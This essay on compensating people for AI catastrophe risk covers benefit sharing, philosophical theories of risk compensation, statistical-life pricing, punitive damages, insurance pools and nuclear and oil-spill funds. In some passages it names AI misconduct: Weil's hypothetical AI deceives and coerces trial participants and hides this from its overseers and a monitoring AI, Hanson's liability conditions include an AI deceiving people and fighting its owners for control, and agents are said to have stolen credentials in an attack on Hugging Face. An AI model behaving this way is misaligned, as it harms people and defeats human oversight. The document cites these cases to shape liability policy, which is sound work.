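The most detailed survey of ways to share the gains from AI internationally is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere. The paper describes three motives for sharing: economic development, letting poorer countries make their own technological choices, and political aims such as winning partners for agreements on AI. It also distinguishes three things that countries or companies can share: the money AI earns, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build them, such as computing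 power and data.

Money is the most flexible option because people can spend it on whatever they need most, but nobody has yet raised much of it. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a voluntary global fund of $3 billion to build up poorer countries' abilities in AI. Divided among the poorer half of humanity, that would be a single payment of 75 cents each, while offsetting a 1% risk of extinction for the farmer would take about $60 a year. The fund isn't meant to compensate people for risk, so the comparison only shows how far existing proposals are from doing that.

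Access can reach people faster, and developers can withdraw it if someone misuses a system. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics, about $50,000 per clinic. But more than two billion people are still offline. Countries that rely on access also depend on decisions made elsewhere. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, though it exempted 18 close allies, including Australia. The next administration withdrew the rule that May.

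Being able to build AI would reduce this dependence. At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a partnership that funds openly available AI tools and data, with an initial $400 million. The New Delhi summit produced a voluntary charter on spreading access to basic AI resources. Most of this support helps countries use AI or build modest systems. A model that understands Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, is one such system and adds almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe.

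Sharing the means to build frontier AI, however, could increase the risk it is meant to make up for. If five companies together ran a 1% risk of extinction, and richer countries helped five more, equally careful developers reach the same level, the total risk would rise to about 2%. A farmer in a country that takes no part in development would then need twice the gain to make up for it. More developers would also mean more places from which criminals could steal a model, and more pressure to release quickly.

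Something similar happened with nuclear technology. In the 1950s the United States and its allies began sharing research reactors for peaceful use. In 1974 India tested its first nuclear explosive, made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The opposing worry is that a few American and Chinese companies would otherwise hold enormous power over everyone else, and people in other countries have good reason to fear that too. Those countries could gain some control without building rival frontier models. For example, a group of them could have a vote on when an existing developer may release a model, and a guaranteed supply of computing power to run it. No such arrangement exists. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, which give every country information and a place to speak, but no power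 over releases. In September 2026 Australia joined more than 20 countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models.

### The seabed and the vaccines

Governments have tried before to share the gains from resources and knowledge that no single country could fairly claim. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declared the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, the common heritage of mankind. An international authority licenses exploration and would share any payments from mining, with special regard for developing countries.

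A company that wants to mine the international seabed normally has to identify an area big enough for two mines of equal value, and the International Seabed Authority reserves half for itself or for developing countries. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, as adopted in 1982, also obliged miners to pass on their technology. The United States refused to join, partly because of that clause, and a 1994 agreement replaced it with purchases on commercial terms.

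No commercial seabed mining has taken place in the more than 40 years since the convention, so nobody has received a payment from it. Developing countries have received some training and the right to sponsor exploration in the reserved areas. But The Metals Company, based in Canada, owns the firms that Nauru and Tonga sponsor there, so much of the profit from those sites would go to its shareholders. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, and the company applied for them. A country that never joined a sharing scheme may therefore bypass it when the gains are close, and a country with frontier AI companies could do the same.

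With vaccines, poorer countries had virus samples to bargain with. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). An Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, and Indonesia doubted that its own people would be able to get it. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement on influenza. Companies that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories pay about $28 million a year between them, and manufacturers have signed contracts that reserve part of their future pandemic vaccine for the WHO. The money has paid for better laboratories, but no flu pandemic has yet tested the vaccine contracts.

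The WHO's members adopted a wider pandemic agreement in May 2025. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and medicines available to the WHO as they produce them during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that. Governments left the details to an annex, which they must adopt before countries can sign the agreement. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, so no doses have been supplied under it yet.

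There was no such agreement during Covid-19. COVAX, the international programme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but shipped less than half of that in time. Rich countries had already ordered most of the early supply for themselves.

Both comparisons suggest settling the terms before there is anything to divide, and the flu agreement worked best where companies paid every year instead of after a success. But Indonesia got its agreement because it could withhold something others needed. Australia can bargain with its land, energy and copyright law. Malawi has little that frontier AI companies need, so it can expect little from a scheme based on exchange. Its claim has to rest on the duty not to endanger its people.

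## Paying people in advance for being exposed

If Malawi's claim rests on the duty not to endanger its people, a company that endangers them anyway could at least pay them for the danger. Unlike benefit-sharing or damages, such ex ante compensation would reach the farmer however the project turned out:

| How the project ends | Benefit-sharing | Damages | Ex ante compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no money and does no harm | Nothing | Nothing | She has the money |
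| It succeeds | She gets a share | Nothing | She has the money |
| It causes a catastrophe | Little or nothing | Whatever the company has left, if she survives to collect it | She has had the money |

An advance payment is also the hardest for a company to afford, because it falls due before the project has earned anything.

### Nozick's options for risky acts

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick also asks how his preference for bargaining before crossing someone's boundaries applies to a risky act, which may never end up crossing one. He lists these ways of treating it:

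1. Forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if they pay or no harm follows.
2. Allow it if the risk-taker compensates the people who actually come to harm.
3. Allow it if the risk-taker compensates everyone who runs the risk.

He thinks it makes sense to pay everyone exposed if imposing a risk itself crosses the boundary, perhaps because it frightens people. Death is the hardest case, and he suggests that if nobody can really compensate the dead, the next best thing might be to pay everyone who runs the risk. This is the main argument for paying people before a catastrophe.

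Nozick shows that people can turn payment for risk into payment for harm, and the reverse. Suppose a project gives each of a million people a one in a million chance of dying, and each of them gets $2. They can pool the money, so that the family of the one expected victim receives $2 million. Or suppose the estate of anyone the project kills has a legal right to $2 million. People can sell that right to a firm that buys many such rights, for a little money now.

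Neither conversion works for extinction. The pool would owe money to everyone or to no one, and nobody would be left at the firm that bought the rights to collect on them. After a pandemic, the firm might survive, but it would have to collect from an AI company that couldn't pay, so it would offer very little for the rights.

Nozick doesn't think payment is always enough. Suppose a stranger says he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does. You might consider that a fair price for a broken arm and still spend the month afraid. An extra $500 wouldn't calm you, because you would dwell on the injury rather than the money. You would probably stay calm if he said he might take your car on similar terms. People whose arms he doesn't break get nothing for their month of worry. Nozick would therefore forbid acts that spread this kind of fear, even with full compensation.

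A one in a million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would frighten hardly anyone, but a 1% chance would frighten people if they believed it. Fear is an awkward basis for payment, because a company that reassured the public with advertising would owe less than a frank one, even though people would be in just as much danger. Nozick raises a similar problem in a footnote, asking whether the risk-taker could hand out tranquillisers instead of money.

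Nozick also asks whether people who couldn't pay for the harm they risk may do risky things at all. He imagines an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If others forbid him to drive for their own safety, Nozick thinks they should make up for the disadvantage, which could mean paying for taxis. But he limits this duty to ordinary activities that almost everyone takes part in. A manufacturer with an unusually dangerous process gets nothing when the neighbours stop it, because losing your most profitable option is not a special disadvantage if you have others. AI companies look much more like the manufacturer, so on this view a government that stopped one because the company couldn't pay for the harm it risked would owe the founders nothing.

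### McCarthy's risk-liability theory

The philosopher David McCarthy bases payment on the risk itself, whether or not it frightens anyone. Standard theories hold people liable only for harm they have caused, usually through some fault. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, McCarthy's *Liability and Risk* (1996) criticises each part of that view and bases liability mainly on the risk one person imposed on another.

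McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) fits this into a theory of rights. He holds that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, but that someone may still impose a risk if the benefit sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person exposed. The risk-taker then owes compensation. Similarly, if you are away on holiday and your neighbour needs some of your medicine to stay alive, he may take it, but he owes you for it afterwards.

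McCarthy describes two ways to compensate people for risk. If somebody puts you at a one in ten risk of losing $100, the Direct Payment Rule requires them to give you $10 immediately. The Natural Lottery Rule requires them to guarantee you $100 if the loss happens and nothing otherwise. McCarthy argues that a reliable guarantee compensates you fully for the risk, since you end up no worse off either way. He prefers it for most risks because it takes much less work. With a one in 10,000 risk, direct payments would change hands 10,000 times as often, and somebody would have to calculate the probability, which the guarantee doesn't require.

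So ordinary damages already compensate people for risk, provided the guarantee of payment is reliable. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing a $50 trillion pandemic. It can guarantee at most $1 trillion of the loss, so it would owe people 1% of the other $49 trillion in advance. That is $490 billion, about half of the company's value. If the risk were extinction, the guarantee would be worthless and the company would owe the full expected loss in advance. Calculating these advance payments again requires knowing the probability.

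### Objections to paying for risk

Handfield and Pisciotta's 2005 paper *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends McCarthy against several legal objections. It discusses his case of Jones, a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, slightly raising her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits until she falls ill, no sum it awards will make up for her early death. A payment now might compensate her for the risk, because she could have accepted a small risk for a price. People exposed to the risk of an AI catastrophe are in much the same position.

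The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein objected that a theory like this can't explain why courts base liability on carelessness or set damages by the victim's actual loss. Handfield and Pisciotta reply that the Natural Lottery Rule explains the damages, and that a supporter could account for carelessness by counting people as imposing a risk only if they break the duty to take care. That would bring the theory close to existing law. But a developer that took every reasonable precaution and still left a 1% chance of extinction would then count as imposing no risk on the farmer, and would owe her nothing.

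Another objection comes from the work of the legal scholar Stephen Perry, who doubts that a risk is itself a harm. If someone plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't fire, physics may already have settled where the bullet was. In that case the real chance of your death was zero, and the one in six reflected only what people didn't know. Handfield and Pisciotta answer that imposing a risk can be wrong without being a harm. They think the probability that counts is the one we could reasonably expect the person imposing the risk to estimate from the available evidence.

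That standard is appropriate for AI companies because it doesn't let them excuse themselves by guessing that the risk is low. But reasonable people's estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to Amodei's 10% or more. At a fixed price per unit of risk, a company that accepted an estimate of 10% would owe 100,000 times as much as one that accepted an estimate of one in a million.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, objects that paying people in advance can leave those who are harmed with too little. In the paper's example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel, loses his left arm when a piece of a passing plane falls on his field. His lifetime risk was one in a million, and ten million people live under flight paths as he does. Endörfer argues that contractualists who judge risks beforehand can support only compensation discounted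 by the small chance of harm. If an arm were worth $500,000, Jeb would get 50 cents. Endörfer calls this result callous and thinks Jeb should be compensated for the loss of his arm.

Pooling would fix Jeb's case. Ten million payments of 50 cents make $5 million, enough to give each of the ten expected victims $500,000. So the objection is mainly to paying people separately and leaving the victims without further help. It has more force when millions of people are harmed at once, because the pool would then be split among too many victims to give each of them much. Someone who lost her family in a pandemic is unlikely to accept that an old payment means the company owes her nothing more. An advance payment should therefore reduce what the company owes afterwards without cancelling it.

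### A price for everyone

Economists put a price on small risks of death with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people accept or pay for a small change in their risk, divided by that change. If workers want an extra $200 a year for a job that adds a one in 10,000 chance of dying each year, the value is $2 million.

The table below uses a value of $2 million for every life and a world population of 8.2 billion. The $2 million is only an illustration. It is roughly a sixth of the value American regulators use, and average output per person worldwide is also about a sixth of America's.

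| Chance that everyone dies | Payment to each person | Total | Compared with world output of $120 trillion a year | Compared with the yearly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, about $131 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $164 trillion | 16 months of it | 1,250 times as much |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200 | $1.64 trillion | 5 days of it | 12.5 times as much |
| 1 in a million | $2 | $16.4 billion | 72 minutes of it | An eighth of it |

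If the two companies spent all their revenue on these payments, they could cover a risk of about 1 in 125,000 a year. Even governments couldn't fund the payments for a 1% risk. The world can't compensate itself for a danger out of its existing wealth, because the people receiving the money already own that wealth. Redistribution would still compensate the poor, but the average person could be better off only if the project itself produced extra goods.

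The smallest payment has the opposite problem. Delivering $2 to someone in a remote village might cost more than $2, and nobody would sue for so little. Nozick saw this difficulty with polluters who cost each American 20 cents, and suggested that lawyers could sue on behalf of everyone and keep the money people didn't claim.

Tiny risks to many people also add up. McCarthy imagines Smith, who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical without paying for safe disposal. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a one in 100,000 chance of dying, and pouring it in a river would give a million people a one in a million chance each. McCarthy thinks that if using the pond is wrong, using the river must be too. He therefore rejects the idea that people have rights only against high risks.

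### Why the price breaks down at large risks

Multiplying the risk by a fixed price is fair enough at one in a million. At 1% it is already slightly too low, and at 10% it is badly wrong. The usual model, set out by Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, shows why. Let p be a person's chance of survival and c her wealth. Let u(c) be her well-being if she lives, and v(c) the value to her of leaving that wealth behind if she dies. Her prospects are then p·u(c) + (1 − p)·v(c), from which the price of a small risk follows:

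value of a statistical life = [u(c) − v(c)] / [p·u′(c) + (1 − p)·v′(c)]

The numerator is what she loses by dying, and the denominator is what an extra dollar is worth to her on average. As the risk grows, p falls, and if she cares little about what she leaves behind, the extra dollar is worth less because she is less likely to be alive to spend it. Each additional unit of risk therefore requires a larger payment than the last.

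Extra money is also worth less to people as they get richer. The next table combines the two effects for someone who values a year of life at six times her annual income and places no value on what she leaves behind. It gives the permanent raise she would need to accept a one-time risk of extinction. The last two columns use formulas for well-being from Charles Jones's calculations, one in which well-being keeps rising with income and one in which it has a ceiling.

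| Risk | Raise at a fixed price | Raise she needs, no ceiling | Raise she needs, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 200% |
| 25% | 150% | 640% | No sum is enough |

With a ceiling, no sum is enough for any risk above one in seven, which lies within the range Amodei gave in 2023.

People also tend to ask more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it, partly because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask. In the version without a ceiling, the same person would give up 45% of her income to remove a 10% risk but would want a 95% raise to take one on. If she has a right not to face the risk, she should be paid what she would accept, and official values that come from asking people what they would pay are too low for this purpose.

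The value of a statistical life is also estimated from people's choices about risks to their own lives. A window cleaner who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects that if he dies, his children will live on and inherit something. Suppose his well-being is 6 if he lives and 1 if he dies with his family provided for. He loses 5 in an ordinary accident but 6 in an extinction, because no family would be left to provide for. That loss is 20% larger, even before counting what he would give to keep his children alive. The extra pay also could not buy him their company or anyone else's. So his wage is very weak evidence of what he would accept for a chance of everyone dying together.

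### Rich lives and poor lives

The formula also gives a higher price for richer people, because they lose more well-being by dying and an extra dollar means less to them. Suppose well-being is 6 plus the natural logarithm of income divided by the farmer's $1,000 a year. The farmer then scores 6 and the lawyer, on $100,000, scores 10.6. The standard method gives the lawyer's life a value about 177 times the farmer's, although the lawyer's income is only 100 times as high.

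Adler and colleagues compare this standard method with others that measure well-being instead of money. Under the utilitarian measure, which adds up everyone's well-being, saving the lawyer is worth 10.6 and saving the farmer 6, so the ratio falls from 177 to 1.8. Prioritarian measures give extra weight to people who are worse off, and Adler and colleagues show that such measures need not favour the rich at all. One of them adds up the logarithms of people's expected well-being. It gives the lawyer and the farmer the same value if neither cares about bequests and both would otherwise be equally likely to survive.

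Governments mostly avoid the problem by using one figure for all their citizens. Adler and colleagues mention that American officials rejected a higher value for airline passengers, who are richer than average, although the passengers would have borne the rule's costs as well as received its benefits. A lower value for older people in air-pollution rules also met strong resistance. Governments choose a single figure because they think it is fair. The standard and utilitarian methods don't give everybody equal value, and the prioritarian methods do so only under restrictive assumptions.

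Using one value for the whole world would favour the poor, as a flat yearly payment would. If payments for a 1% risk followed income, the poorer half of humanity, with about 8% of the world's income, would get $13 trillion of the $164 trillion, or around $3,200 each. With a single value they would get $82 trillion, or $20,000 each. The farmer would receive nearly seven times the $3,000 she might settle for. The lawyer would want at least $300,000 and receive far less, but that seems tolerable because the lawyer stands to gain much more from AI in other ways.

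The choice also affects how careful a company should be. Suppose a safety measure would cut each person's risk of dying from an engineered virus by one in 100,000 in a poor country of 20 million people, saving 200 lives on average. Those lives count for $60 million at the farmer's own value of $300,000 each, and for $400 million at $2 million each. If the measure cost $100 million, a company that compared costs and benefits would adopt it only at the higher value.

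There is a reasonable argument for lower values when poor people pay for their own safety. If Malawi's government spent as much per life saved as the United States does, it would have little left for schools and food, and its citizens might well object. But the argument does not apply when a foreign company creates the danger and ought to pay for it.

### Payment without permission

Nozick would allow people to cross a boundary and pay afterwards only where getting consent first is impossible or very costly, and even then not always. An AI company would have to ask 8.2 billion people, but ten minutes of everyone's time is worth about $10 billion at the average income, less than the total payment for a one in a million risk. The bigger difficulty is that many people would say no, and Nozick explicitly doesn't accept refusal as a reason to go ahead without consent.

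A company might reply that some people would refuse only to get a better price. If the project needed everybody's agreement, the last person to sign could demand almost all the profit. That is another reason not to give each individual a veto, but a country could still vote on an offer, or a company could raise the payment until, say, nine in ten people in every region would accept it. The remaining tenth would face the risk against their will, as minorities do under any law. Payment combined with such a vote would justify far more than payment alone.

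McCarthy thinks imposing a risk may be permissible because the person consents or because the good sufficiently outweighs the burden. The risk-taker owes compensation for imposing the risk, but paying it doesn't make imposing the risk permissible. He thinks the risk-taker should usually seek consent even when the balance of good favours going ahead, unless asking is too onerous. In ordinary circumstances, he thinks, no amount of good could justify exposing someone to a high dose of radiation without their consent. Imposing a 1% chance of death without consent seems impermissible too. Paying the farmer would make the exposure less wrong, since she could use the money while she lived, but it would not make it permissible.

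If the risk is one in a million, the payment might be enough, since people already accept risks of that size from drivers without being paid.

Offering money can also make people less willing to accept a danger. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community. About half agreed, but only about a quarter did when the offer included a yearly payment. Some people probably took the money as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought, or as a bribe. Those who had been willing out of duty may have felt that the payment turned a public service into a sale. An AI company that offered everyone $20,000 would reveal roughly how dangerous it thought its work was, and that information might help public debate more than the money would.

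### Whether paying would discourage the risk

Payment in advance gets around part of the judgment-proof problem, because the company pays for the chance of harm instead of the whole harm. If the company with the 1% risk of a $50 trillion pandemic had to pay the expected loss of $500 billion beforehand, it would give up the project, which would gain it only $100 billion. It would also have a reason to do the $20 billion of extra testing that halves the risk, since the testing would cut its bill by $250 billion.

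Like full liability, the bill might stop a project that would do users a lot of good. Taxpayers could then cover part of the bill on users' behalf, as long as their contribution didn't depend on the risk. Suppose they put in a fixed $400 billion. The company would break even without the testing and make $230 billion with it. If taxpayers paid the whole bill, whatever it came to, the company would have no reason to test.

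A company that pays people according to the known danger has a reason to argue the estimate down and, worse, to avoid looking for new dangers, because every alarming test result would raise its payments. An independent body would therefore have to set the estimate, starting high and lowering it only when the company produced good evidence of safety. A flat fee for each model would be easier to run but, like a fixed percentage of profits, would give the company no reason to make the model safer.

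Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's Risk Compensation Principle would cover payments for exposure to AI risk. The funds and gifts that OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Senator Sanders have since proposed would not pay people for that exposure. The SpaceX shares come closest in timing, because children are due to receive them whether or not AI succeeds. But each child would get two shares regardless of how dangerous the company's models became.

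## Liability, insurance and compensation funds

No AI company pays people in advance for endangering them, so victims of a disaster would depend on liability law, insurance and compensation funds. These can compensate victims, deter companies, or do both. Ordinary damages do both, up to the amount the company and its insurers can pay, whereas a fine paid to the Treasury only deters and a taxpayer-financed relief fund only compensates.

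### Damages for near-misses

Because nobody can collect full compensation after a catastrophe, Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts make developers pay more after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Developers would be strictly liable, so even careful ones would owe compensation for victims' losses plus punitive damages. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would base them on the catastrophic harm the developer risked.

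He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from the weaker AI that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The damages are then:

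- **Compensation:** 100 × $100,000 = $10 million
- **Expected loss from the catastrophe:** 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion
- **Punitive damages for each participant:** $2 billion / 100 = $20 million

The developer pays $2.01 billion instead of $10 million. A developer that expected this bill would spend up to $1 billion on a safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe.

The general formula is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

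S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total loss that the developer should have expected to cause and could pay for. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is its average over all the injuries. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

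Suppose the system also made billing errors that cost 100 clinics $100,000 each. Better billing software would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so EP might be 0.2 for the clinics and 1 for the participants, averaging 0.6. Each participant would then get $16.7 million and each clinic $3.3 million. The total would still be $2 billion, but the developer would gain most by preventing deception, the more dangerous failure.

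The clinical trial example gives the right award only if the accident was certain to happen. If the accident had a one in ten chance, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the risk it imposed. Setting CT to the expected loss, here $1 million, corrects this by raising the award to $20 billion. But Weil also suggests that juries could measure the harm the system actually did, which would bring the award back to $2 billion.

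The rarer near-misses are, the larger the awards have to be. If a company worth $1 trillion ran a 1% risk of a $50 trillion pandemic and a near-miss were certain to come first, the award would be $500 billion, half of what the company is worth. If a near-miss had only a one in four chance of happening, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which the company couldn't pay. The company could cover only a much smaller risk of extinction, because eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion. Even if a near-miss were certain, the company could pay the award only if the risk of extinction were at most one in 80,000.

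### Estimates, courts and who gets the money

To estimate N, Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would multiply the probability that the system is capable of causing a catastrophe that way by the probability that it would do so if it could. The sum of these products is a minimum, since the evaluators may have missed some ways. The jury should rely on what a reasonable developer could have known when it trained or released the system.

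In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil said that juries' estimates of the danger needn't be precise as long as they don't err systematically in one direction. That is a lot to hope for when experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100,000. He argues more convincingly that any safety rule rests on some estimate of the danger, and that a regulator has to make it before seeing how the system fails.

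Courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They or a legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the size of the awards is harder to change. Each participant in the example gets punitive damages of 200 times the actual loss, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards much above nine times the loss would be constitutional. Weil points to precedents for higher multiples, but a statute alone couldn't remove a constitutional limit.

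Companies might also work hard to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil concedes this in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which is why he emphasizes EP so heavily. But the formula can't help if a company eliminates every small accident, because then nobody can sue.

Full liability might discourage developers from providing benefits to the public, so Weil would reward those benefits directly with grants, tax credits or prizes. He thinks leaving other people to bear companies' risks is a poorly targeted subsidy. If developers could cut the danger substantially without losing much of the benefit, liability would mostly push them to do that.

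The punitive damages would go to the 100 participants. The farmer in Malawi, who faced the same 0.2% chance of catastrophe, would benefit only from any extra caution the award prompted. If the $2 billion were divided among everyone exposed, she would get 25 cents.

### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had published a simpler scheme on his blog in 2023, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is the scenario in which an AI improves itself very fast, its values change without its owners noticing, and it ends up killing everyone. Hanson thinks this less likely than some people do, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if they were right and cost little if they were wrong. He argued that for every such disaster there should be many near-misses, so companies that had reason to avoid those would also be avoiding the worst case. Liability would again be strict, and the damages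 would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and N here is the number of these conditions that helped to cause it:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

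Policymakers would choose M and F. Suppose M is $10 million, F is 4, and the attack on Hugging Face did $10 million of harm. At least three conditions arguably hold, since the agents acted on their own, they stole credentials, and OpenAI had already missed warning signs. OpenAI would then owe $20 million × 4³, or $1.28 billion. That is almost 13 times the value of the computing power that Hugging Face's chief asked for. A fourth condition would raise the sum to $5.1 billion, and all eight would raise it to $1.3 trillion.

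Hanson's jury would count conditions instead of estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which is an advantage, but his list fits only one kind of catastrophe. A model that obediently helped a terrorist design a virus might meet only one or two of the conditions, so the multiplier would stay small even if the attack had nearly killed millions. In 2024 Hanson added that most of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims, which could mean a fund for everyone exposed, though he didn't specify one.

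Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known proponent of the foom scenario, said he could see this regime helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

### Required insurance

Hanson and Weil would both require developers to carry insurance so that they can pay any damages a court awards. A response to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, proposes cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious AI developers. Weil told Filan that policies currently tend to stop at about $10 billion, so a $100 billion requirement would halt any company that couldn't cover the rest itself.

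Weil proposes that the required insurance cover increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company couldn't deploy a model unless an insurer or its investors agreed to back it financially. This is close to licensing, with insurers as the licensing authority, and unlike a lawsuit it takes effect before anyone gets hurt. However, an insurer that has sold $10 billion of cover loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $50 trillion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference.

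### The nuclear model

Nuclear power has a liability system for accidents that one company can't afford. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners must accept liability for harm to the public and, after a severe release, waive most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of money:

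| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Payments after an accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million for each | About $15 billion |
| Possible 5% surcharge on those payments | The same owners | About $0.8 billion |
| **Cap for one accident** | | **About $16.3 billion** |

Reactor owners pay their share of the second layer only after an accident has used up the first. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. If damages exceed the cap, Congress decides whether to pay more and how to fund it. Congress has extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

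Supporters say it assures victims of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly. The evidence comes mainly from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had money ready by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave. They advanced living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The total came to about $71 million, though the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well its pooled payments would work.

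Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. The industry regards the limits as a prerequisite for building new reactors, which supports the critics because it implies that the limits are valuable to owners.

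The act is also a weak deterrent. Every reactor owes the same share of the second layer, so an owner whose carelessness caused a $15 billion accident would pay no more into it per reactor than any other owner. Sharing the cost does give owners a reason to watch each other, and after Three Mile Island they founded an institute that inspects their plants, but most of the pressure for safety comes from the regulator.

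Weil thinks the nuclear liability model doesn't suit frontier AI. The law on nuclear accidents can concentrate on paying victims because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Since nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, he wants developers, or their insurers, to carry the risk of the worst outcomes.

A pool of the same size would at least be cheap, since six companies could fill it with $2.5 billion each, about two weeks of Anthropic's current revenue. American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, but the two layers of cover under nuclear law replace what is missing. No similar arrangement replaces the cover that people lose when insurers exclude AI.

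### Pools, mutuals and bonds

A proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would improve on equal shares. If a frontier company couldn't pay all the damages it owed, the other frontier companies would cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from factors such as computing power and AI revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses financial measures to set what American banks pay for deposit insurance. Computing power and revenue measure size more than care, so a company that doubled its testing would still owe the same share. Adding the results of independent safety evaluations to the formula would partly fix this.

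Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual for frontier developers, meaning an insurer owned by its policyholders. Nuclear reactor owners already use one to insure damage to their own plants. The members understand the technology better than an outside insurer would, and they lose money if one of them is reckless. But a frontier AI mutual would have few members with similar methods, so one overlooked flaw could cause losses for all of them at once. More than 80% of deployments already depend on three model providers. Trout and colleagues therefore advise ordinary insurers for now to exclude losses from a failure at one of those providers. This increases the need for the mutual but also makes its task harder.

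Catastrophe bonds are another possible source of compensation. Investors put money into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, the trust pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims can be paid even if the company responsible is bankrupt. The trigger for a hurricane bond can be as simple as a wind speed, but an AI bond would need a definition of disaster precise enough to prevent years of argument.

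The interest rate would also serve as a public estimate of the danger, made by people with money at stake and no reason to favor the developer. It would not reflect the risk of extinction, because investors would not be alive to bear the loss. The market for such bonds, which mostly cover storms and earthquakes, was worth only a little over $50 billion in 2025, or 0.1% of the pandemic's $50 trillion cost.

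### Funds for harm across borders

A no-fault fund compensates people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. Countries use such funds for rare injuries from vaccines, and Tran considers them as a model for AI harm that crosses borders. They would matter most in countries with weak courts and few insurers, where relying on private insurance would make access to compensation even more unequal. Victims would still have to show that AI caused the harm, unless the fund covered every disaster of a certain type whatever its cause. Showing this could be nearly impossible with an engineered virus.

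An international fund has compensated for oil spills since the 1970s. The ship's owner is strictly liable up to a limit and must carry insurance, and the fund, which is financed by oil importers, pays above that limit. When the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the scheme had about €170 million available, but Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.4 billion. The United States never joined and relies on its own fund. It could do the same if an international fund were set up for AI, which would leave most frontier companies outside the scheme.

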